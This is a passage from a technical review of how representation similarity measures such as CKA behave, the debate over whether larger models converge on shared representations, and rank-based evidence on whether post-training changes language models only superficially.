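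A general rule such as "above 0.9 counts as similar" therefore has no basis. The score at which each component appeared depended mostly on how the recording's variance was spread, since random data with the same variances gave nearly the same results. Researchers could use this to work out what a given score requires for their own data. (The order also depends partly on the optimisation method, as the paper acknowledges.)

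These results are compatible with the proposal in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA can be interpreted as the average agreement between linear decoders across random targets. This average can be high despite complete failure on one particular task. The paper also gives a formula for agreement on the worst possible target, which a researcher could report alongside CKA.

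### Similar readouts from differently organised units

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that CKA and Procrustes compare what an observer could decode from a whole population of units but ignore how individual units encode the inputs. The same is true of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tabulates the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system and correlates the two tables.

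To demonstrate this, the researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving some an extra objective that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. This left accuracy at about 98.5%. They then compared both kinds with ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each kind.

| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
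| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. We should expect this from measures that ignore rotations, because a rotation can turn specialised units into mixed ones. *Geometric Stability* isolates the effect by rotating a representation onto its own principal components. The researcher split the units into random halves and compared the distances between inputs in each half. The rotation reduced the agreement between the halves from 0.903 to nearly 0 but left CKA at exactly 1.

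Anyone who plans to delete single units or trace circuits through them needs to know about such differences. The evidence that these differences affect behaviour is weaker, because the result in the fourth row of the table follows almost directly from the extra objective and the gap on blurred digits is only 3.6 percentage points.

### When the measure changes a ranking

If two models each reproduce some of a target's components exactly and miss the rest, we can rank them by their similarity to the target. When one model reproduces all the components the other does and more, CKA and Procrustes both rank it higher. The two measures can rank the models differently only if each model reproduces a component that the other misses.

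For example, suppose the target has one component with 40% of the variance and 60 components with 1% each. Model A reproduces only the large component, and model B reproduces only the 60 small ones. Model A scores far higher on CKA (0.98 versus 0.19), but model B scores higher on Procrustes (0.77 versus 0.63).

The measures mostly agree when a comparison includes models that are clearly better or worse than others, as many comparisons do. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026) ranked 27 representations of speech by how well they preserve the arrangement of vowels. The reference for each of 15 languages was a map of its vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, measured directly from recordings. The representations included trained speech models, standard sound spectra, untrained networks and a model trained only on images. The table gives the rank correlations between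 the rankings.

| Measures compared | All 27 | 16 without the controls | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

Much of the agreement in the first column arises because trained models are easy to tell apart from controls such as untrained networks. Without the controls, the order depended more on the measure. The study's version of Procrustes also first reduced every representation to two dimensions, which removes most of the weak directions that normally make its results differ from CKA's. Even so, the trained speech models scored higher than the sound spectra on all three measures, by broadly similar margins.

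The study argues that researchers should focus less on the measure and more on what they compare. The gap between speech models and spectra was 0.0545, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two random sets of five English vowels. For rankings, the argument holds only when there are few vowels. Rankings of the 16 candidates from two random sets of 14 English vowels had a correlation of 0.838, so the choice of vowels mattered less than the choice between RSA and Procrustes. With sets of five, the correlation fell to 0.313.

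CKA and RSA also broadly agreed on brain data in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025). Their scores had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions, and both showed the same two main pathways. CKA gave relatively higher scores to one region further along the visual system and lower scores to early visual areas.

Similarity measures are less likely to agree when the candidate models are all reasonably good. In the monkey study, they disagreed about which of several recurrent networks, all trained on the monkeys' task, most resembled the recordings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared all 91 pairs of 14 language models to test whether more capable pairs were more alike. The rank correlation between a pair's similarity and the capability of its weaker model was 0.68 under RSA and 0.40 when similarity was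 measured by counting shared nearest neighbours. Under CKA it was −0.38, so more capable pairs tended to score as less alike.

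## Whether larger models converge on the same representation

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the world that produced them corresponds to the objects.

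### The claim and its evidence

The main experiment compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models trained in five different ways. The vision models processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and the language models processed the captions. For each image, the researchers listed the ten other images closest to it in the vision model's representation and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's representation. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the images. They computed it for every pair of layers and kept the highest value.

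Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models better. The scores reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared entries in lists of ten. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the overlap is clearly real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from what captions leave out, since more detailed captions raised the score. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of the 19 image tasks were also more similar to each other.

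Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world for models that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. In such a model, the dot product of the representations of two observations a and b becomes log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] plus a constant. If every image and every sentence identified an event exactly, these probabilities would be the same for images and sentences, and so would the dot products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions don't meet this condition.

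Centring removes the constant, so the proof implies a CKA of exactly 1. However, the researchers' first attempts with CKA found only "a very weak trend", even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it also counts how models place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. This is a reasonable argument for a weaker measure, but the evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one they proved.

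### How CKA rises with size

CKA is above zero on average even for unrelated networks, as a small example shows. Suppose two networks have one unit each and process four inputs. The first unit's responses are (1, 1, −1, −1). The second unit responds with 1 to two inputs chosen at random and −1 to the other two. Four inputs can be split into two pairs in three ways. One matches the first unit's split and gives a CKA of 1, while the other two give 0, so the average for unrelated units is 1/3.

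Most of this comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is never negative, so the diagonals add to the numerator of CKA even when the networks have nothing in common. The unbiased estimator of the numerator, which Song and colleagues derived in 2012, leaves them out. Let K and L be the two tables with zeros on their diagonals. The estimator is

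H(K, L) = [A + B/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2C/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)),

where A is the sum of the products of matching entries, B is the sum of all entries of K times the sum of all entries of L, and C is the dot product of their row sums. The second and third terms do the work of centring without using the diagonal. Unbiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)·H(L, L)).

| | Same split | Different split |
|---|---|---|
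| A | 12 | −4 |
| B | 16 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| H(K, L) | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| Ordinary CKA | 1 | 0 |
| Unbiased CKA | 1 | −0.5 |

A random split is the same one time in three, so unbiased CKA averages (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0.

The inflation also affects networks that are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* considers two networks whose units have equal variance and correlate only with their counterparts in the other network. If that correlation is 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25 at any width. With n inputs and p units per network, the ordinary formula gives about (0.25n + p)/(n + p).

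| Units | True CKA | Ordinary CKA from 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Real networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the effect on them is smaller. But width still matters in a study of whether larger models are more alike, and the Wikipedia comparison has only 1,024 inputs for models with up to eight times as many units. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the width.

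Depth also raises scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. The largest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real increase is smaller, but it still favours deeper models.

### The permutation baseline

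*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for width and depth together:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions. Use the same shuffle for every layer of the language model, which preserves the resemblance between its layers.
3. Recompute every pair of layers and keep the maximum again.
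4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Sort all the maxima, including T, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold c.
6. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c.

For example, a maximum of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.22. A perfect score remains 1.

The paper applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

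| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only one family of vision models, DINOv2. SVCCA (CCA after removing minor components) also lost its upward trend on these models. PWCCA is of little use here because it has the same problem with wide layers as mean squared CCA.

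The paper concludes that models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for local convergence is strong. The evidence against global convergence is weaker, because the correlation is still 0.45 and a moderate trend is hard to distinguish from none with only 12 language models. All 204 pairs also had a CKA significantly above chance, so vision and language models share some global structure. The dispute is about whether they share more of it as they grow.

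### Calibrating the maximum over layers

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. Because the chance level of CKA rises with the participation ratios of the two layers, some layers have a much higher chance level than others. The threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that matches best. Suppose two language models have these scores, ignoring random variation:

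| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA at the best-matching layer | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chance level at that layer | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Highest chance level at any layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Calibrated as a maximum | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Calibrated at the best-matching layer | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The larger model matches better at the layer that matters, but its calibrated maximum is lower because of a different layer. The permutation test is still valid for testing whether any layers match above chance, but researchers run into this problem when they use the calibrated scores to compare models of different sizes.

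For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues then calibrated CKA at fixed layers, using the original study's preprocessing, which cuts off unusually large activations. In this test, calibration did not change the sign of the trend with language-model size at middle depth or at the last layer. The researchers conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

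Their results also cast doubt on the figures for unbiased CKA. They prove that it averages exactly zero over all shuffles at every pair of layers, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Calibration should therefore subtract very little, so the trend's fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is puzzling. If 0.65 is right, a moderate global trend remains after correcting for width.

### Agreement on neighbours but not on distances

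Shi and colleagues rank the possible claims by strength. If two models' representations have the same distances between inputs, up to a change of scale, they also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same nearest neighbours for every input. Neither implication holds in reverse. The original proof concerns distances up to scale, but the original experiment tested for shared nearest neighbours, which is the weakest of the three claims.

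Two models can order the distances between inputs identically and still have a CKA below 1. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified setting where two models learn the same relationships with different training objectives. If D is the squared distance between two inputs in the first model, their squared distance in the second is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant of the setting. With t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.73, 1.99 and 2.00. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both models, but in the second, moderately distant inputs are almost as far apart as very distant ones.

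*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested local distances with a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and found no agreement above chance for most pairs. This test could easily miss real agreement because it sets nearly all similarities between different inputs close to zero, which leaves little to compare.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test on the same 204 pairs. The test weights each neighbour that two models share by exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are the neighbour's distances in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ penalises mismatches more heavily.

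| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Share of the neighbour score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.001 | 5.8% |

The trend with model size also flattened as τ fell. But the distances in the models still partly agree. If the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, an average mismatch of about 17% would produce roughly these three percentages. The smallest values of τ require a precision that few people would expect from a model of images and a model of text.

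You and colleagues also argue that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They connected all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network of links, and counted the links that two models share. This overlap increased with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that two models share. This explains the high correlation and weakens the argument. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but there was no established trend with size.

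### How local the agreement is

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger collections unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concludes that the shared structure is coarse. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the nearest 0.001% of a million, so two models must agree on much finer distinctions to have the same ten in the larger collection. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale, and found that overlap stays nearly stable if the neighbours remain a fixed share of the inputs. So the neighbour version of the hypothesis holds for the nearest 1%, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to the very closest inputs in a large collection.

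Models can also agree on a broad arrangement while disagreeing on most neighbours. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, compared ten text models on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. The models arranged the average positions of 26 disciplines similarly, according to bias-corrected CKA and other measures. But within a discipline and period, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. Chance would give at most 0.3, since each combination of discipline and period had at least 2,165 papers. Averaging many papers removes much of the disagreement about individual ones, so the models' agreement on disciplines doesn't contradict the weak global trend for single images and captions.

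### Whether training produces the agreement

Shuffling tests whether two models have anything in common, but not whether the similarity came from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the shared architecture. The models also process the same text, so even random weights can preserve some of the same differences between inputs. For language models, a high CKA is therefore poor evidence of learned convergence unless it exceeds the value for untrained models. Similarity between a vision model and a language model is harder to explain without learning, because they process different inputs.

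Theory gives mixed support to the idea that scale drives convergence. Shi and colleagues study linear autoencoders, which compress their input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. They find, much as Braun and colleagues do, that a penalty on large weights makes the distances between inputs agree across training runs. Under idealised training without the penalty, more data doesn't bring the CKA between two runs to 1. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

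Yamins and Nayebi argue that convergence is probably inevitable for networks that solve hard tasks with no spare units. They prove that if the last layers of two such networks match up to a linear map, all their earlier layers match too. But larger models may well have more spare units, so the theorem doesn't show that models become more alike as they grow.

A separate objection is that agreement between models doesn't establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an activation responds to horses and also to cows in poor light, correlations alone can't determine whether it represents "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow". Two models could both have activations like this and be perfectly similar. The paper suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models share statistics of whatever generates their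 data, and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

### Comparisons with brains

Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks resemble brains. In these comparisons, the main bias lowers CKA instead of raising it, because researchers can record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Kang and colleagues treat the recorded activity as N random mixtures of the activity of the whole population. Under this assumption, the CKA between the recording and a fully observed model is approximately the true value times √(N/(N + 1 + PR)), where PR is the participation ratio of the population. If PR is 50, the factor is 0.40 for 10 neurons, 0.70 for 50 and 0.95 for 500.

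The factor is the same for every model, so the ranking of models against one recording should stay the same on average. Comparisons between brain regions are less reliable, since a region can appear less similar to a model just because researchers recorded fewer neurons there or because its activity has more dimensions.

The loss is uneven across principal components. When few neurons are recorded, a strong component still points in nearly the right direction, while weak components mix with one another. In the simplest case, one component is strong and the many others are equal. If the strong component's strength is below a sharp threshold, which depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons, the measured component has almost no relation to the true one.

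To correct for this, Kang and colleagues assume that the population's variances follow a power law and use the recorded data to estimate how quickly the variances fall. They then calculate how much each measured component should overlap with each true one. Finally, they look for the overlaps between the whole population and the model that best reproduce the measured overlaps. In recordings from primate visual cortex, the correction indicated that ordinary CKA severely underestimated the similarity between the cortex and the models. The correction depends on the power-law assumption, and it can recover only the leading components because the recording contains too little information about the rest.

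## Whether post-training changes a language model only superficially

Pre-training teaches a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an instruct model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. If post-training changed only the style of the answers, the base model's abilities and tendencies would remain, and alignment training would deserve less trust. Researchers have investigated whether the change is superficial by studying models' behaviour and, more recently, by computing a single number from each weight matrix.

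### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pre-training, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training, and *LIMA* used 1,000. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) sort the later evidence into three kinds: fine-tuning on a few examples often works well, so does training extra weights totalling less than 1% of the model, and sometimes a carefully written prompt works without changing the weights.

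*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the early tests mostly covered chat, where a change of style helps a lot, rather than skills such as mathematical reasoning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate and measure the superficial part. This part accounted for much of what alignment achieved, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

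The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from below 30% to 72.2%. But the base version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved SmolLM3's score, which fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, its best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its post-training had included the benchmark's training problems, so it may also have learned something new.

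### An unchanged effective rank

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in the weights by computing the effective rank of each weight matrix, a soft count of its directions. The effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals 1 if only one singular value is non-zero, and the full number of directions if all the singular values are the same.

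Wu and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of seven Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, and found almost the same effective rank in both. For example, a key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 before and after post-training. The average effective rank was about 85% of the maximum. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the subspaces the matrices use, and with them the knowledge from pre-training. They took this as new support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

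A matrix can reach an effective rank of 85% of the maximum without any learning. *KiRA* (2026) derives that a large square matrix of random numbers has an effective rank of 80.5% of the maximum, and the value is higher for oblong matrices.

The inference about subspaces doesn't follow either, because the effective rank depends only on the singular values. Rotating a matrix's outputs at random would leave its effective rank unchanged but destroy what the matrix does. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, made a similar change to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. In every attention matrix, they kept the singular values and the singular vectors on one side, but replaced the singular vectors on the other side with the base model's. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85% to 0%.

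Accuracy returned to 84.5% when He and Cao gave the restored side the same rotation that the other side had undergone in post-training. They conclude that post-training scales the singular values almost uniformly and rotates both sides together, and that what the model learned lies in this rotation. The coordinated rotation may be weaker evidence about post-training than they suggest, because when two singular values are nearly equal, any small update strongly mixes their directions, and by almost the same angle on both sides. They compared their results with a separately pre-trained model, but a random update of the same size would be a better comparison.

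Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, made that comparison for the effective rank. He first reproduced Wu and colleagues' finding on two of their models, where post-training changed the average effective rank by 0.13% and 0.06%. He then took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and added to each attention and MLP matrix a random matrix with the same Frobenius norm as the real update.

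| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base plus update with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct model | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model plus random update | 11.9% | not reported |

The random update ruined the model but changed the effective rank by only half a percent. One reason is that an update can't change any singular value by more than the update's spectral norm, so a small update barely changes the large ones. In seven pairs of base and instruct models, the updates were 1 to 13% of the size of the weights, and neither the real nor the random updates changed the effective rank by more than 0.5%. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones, so the real updates have some structure. But the number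 that Wu and colleagues reported can't be used to tell a superficial change from a deep or destructive one.

Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that ran past the length limit. Among the answers that finished, 7 to 8% of the damaged base models' were correct, compared with 63% of the intact model's. Altaf tested damage on only one model and one task, but the experiment by He and Cao supports the same conclusion on another model, with its singular values unchanged.

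### Five ways to count directions

Because the full weight matrix reveals little about a small update, other studies measure the rank of the update itself. Nearly every update from full fine-tuning has full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use softer measures of rank. Let pᵢ be σᵢ² divided by the squared Frobenius norm, also called the energy. The last column applies each measure to a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

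| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of the singular values | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 2.0 |

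The same matrix can therefore have an effective rank of 88 and a stable rank of 2. Its strongest direction holds half of the energy, which makes the stable rank 2, but the 99 weaker directions keep the effective rank high.

Three of these measures belong to one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies:

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The order α sets how much weight the strong directions get. At order 0, the formula counts the non-zero singular values, which is the threshold count with a threshold of zero. Order 2 gives the participation ratio, and as α grows without limit, the formula approaches the stable rank. At order 1 it becomes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which has the same form as the effective rank but uses squared singular values. Squaring lowers the result in the example from 88 to 20. The 90% energy rank isn't a member of the family.

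For any matrix, R_α never increases as α rises, so a stable rank is expected to be lower than a count. The raw values therefore don't show whether an update is concentrated. Altaf compares each value with the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape. For a random m × n matrix, the rule for the spectral norm used earlier gives a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square.

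### Fine-tuning updates beside noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text. One was 10,000 instructions with answers. The other three were controls with no alignment content: Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. For each model, all runs used about the same number of tokens.

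He also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For the control, he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices. "Noise" is the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

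| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction update | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Code update | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Shuffled-words update | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Preference update | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
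| Half-swapped preference update | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |
| Pre-trained weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |

By the threshold count, the instruction update uses 97% of the available directions and looks almost like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, but the tail holds most of the energy. Removing the strongest direction still leaves the stable rank 3.5 times lower than that of noise, so the gap isn't due to a single outlier.

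Earlier work had mainly measured the tail of the spectrum. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) computed the 90% energy rank after training Llama-2-7B further on code. For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix, it took roughly half the directions to capture 90% of the energy in the old weights, the new weights or the update. The paper concluded that full fine-tuning doesn't learn low-rank updates, and noted that adding faint random noise to the weights gives a similar spectrum. The theory behind the 80.5% figure for effective rank implies that a random square matrix needs about 51% of its directions to reach the same threshold, so this measure can hardly distinguish that update from noise. The paper also cautions that a low-rank update might have worked just as well, even if training doesn't usually find one.

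A stable rank far below that of noise is evidence about alignment only if other training gives a different result. On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates were almost equally concentrated. On SmolLM2, their stable ranks were 2.5%, 2.0% and 3.4% respectively, and repeating each run with a new seed and sample changed these by at most 0.03 percentage points. The data therefore affects how concentrated the update is, but instruction data falls between the other two. The code runs took fewer training steps because Python files are long, but when Altaf matched steps instead of tokens, the code updates became even less concentrated.

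The preference runs are a stricter test, because both used the same prompts and answers. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the control was at chance (51%). Yet the two models' updates had nearly the same shape on all five measures. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had found strong leading directions and a persistent tail in preference updates across 12 settings. They also showed that giving prompts the wrong preference pairs harmed the model's behaviour, but didn't measure the effect on the spectrum. Altaf's control suggests that the shape would appear even when there is no preference to learn, although he tested this on only one small model, with one swapped run.

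Shuffled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update on both models. Altaf has no explanation for this. He tested whether this update mainly pushes the model towards common words, but the instruction and code updates do this too.

The same gap between measures appeared in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The threshold count was 91 to 99% of the maximum, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model is not the parent of the released instruction-tuned model, and the cosine between their weights was 0.00. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% for the true update, so a rank measure would not have revealed the mismatch.

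### Trimming the weakest directions

Wu and colleagues also used the effective rank to edit models. Instruct models usually beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem. When each gets many attempts and only one has to be right (a score called pass@k for k attempts), the base model often does better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to post-training narrowing the range of solutions that a model tries. Their method, Timber, moves the instruct model part of the way back:

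1. For each matrix, compute the singular value decomposition of the update and its effective rank, rounded up to a whole number K.
2. Keep the K strongest parts as they are and multiply the remaining parts by a factor λ between 0 and 1. A variant, Timber-L, deletes them.
3. Add the edited update back to the base weights.

Timber raised all seven models' average scores on five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On Qwen3-8B, it did slightly better than deleting parts at other cutoffs. In Qwen3-0.6B's "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, the improvement in pass@k grew with the number of attempts.

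The gains on the five benchmarks are less certain than they appear. Wu and colleagues chose λ from three values using a separate maths test, but in all seven models the chosen value also had the highest or joint highest average on the reported benchmarks. With a different λ, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than without the edit. For Qwen3-0.6B, most of the gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Its score there rose from 23.7% to 28.8%, while guessing would give 25% on average. If the model had guessed every answer, the difference between two scores, each averaged over three passes through the questions, would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a rise of five points is only about two standard errors.

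Altaf tested the edit on Qwen3-0.6B without thinking mode. Because the effective rank of an update is close to that of noise, the cutoff is very high. It kept 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy, so Timber changed only the remaining 1.1% of the energy. For comparison, Altaf also shrank the entire update evenly to about 0.75 of its size. The table shows changes in GSM8K scores in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

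| Edit | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, λ = 0.2 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | +0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) |
| Timber, λ = 0.5 | +0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | +3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.2) |

Timber had no clear effect, while the much simpler even scaling helped. Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues study this kind of scaling as "partial adaptation" in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, prompted by concerns that instruction tuning can make models forget or become wordy. However, scaling doesn't reliably improve models. Wu and colleagues found that on Llama-3.2-1B it helped slightly at a factor of 0.95 and hurt at lower factors. On GPQA-Diamond, a somewhat stronger version of Altaf's even scaling lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, although the interval just included zero.

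Timber changed accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by less than a point at all three values of λ, with intervals of about three points either way. That rules out a five-point gain under Altaf's conditions, but not a gain of one to three points. His prompt and scoring differed from those of Wu and colleagues, and he allowed 2,048 tokens per answer rather than 8,192, though doubling his limit made no real difference. The unedited model scored 25.9%, so GPQA-Diamond is a poor test of this model in either study. Altaf didn't test thinking mode, where the improvement in pass@k was clearest, so that result still needs an independent check.

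Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect little effect from trimming weak directions. They used LoRA, which limits each update to a small number of directions, here 64. When they kept only the 16 strongest directions of each finished update, the model still showed the main change in behaviour, but when they kept only the other 48, it stayed close to the base model. The weak directions seemed to matter more during training, because models restricted to the strongest 16 throughout performed worse than ordinary runs, especially on unfamiliar problems.

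### Overlap without a sign

Two updates can have similar spectra but different directions, so Altaf also compared the directions. For each matrix, he took the 16 strongest output directions of each update and computed the mean squared cosine between the two subspaces they span. He also computed a signed cosine, which treats each update as one long list of numbers. The results below are averages over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

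| Pair of updates | Subspace overlap | Signed cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.080 |
| Instruction data and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data and code | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Real preferences, two seeds | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| Real and half-swapped preferences | 0.27 | 0.040 |

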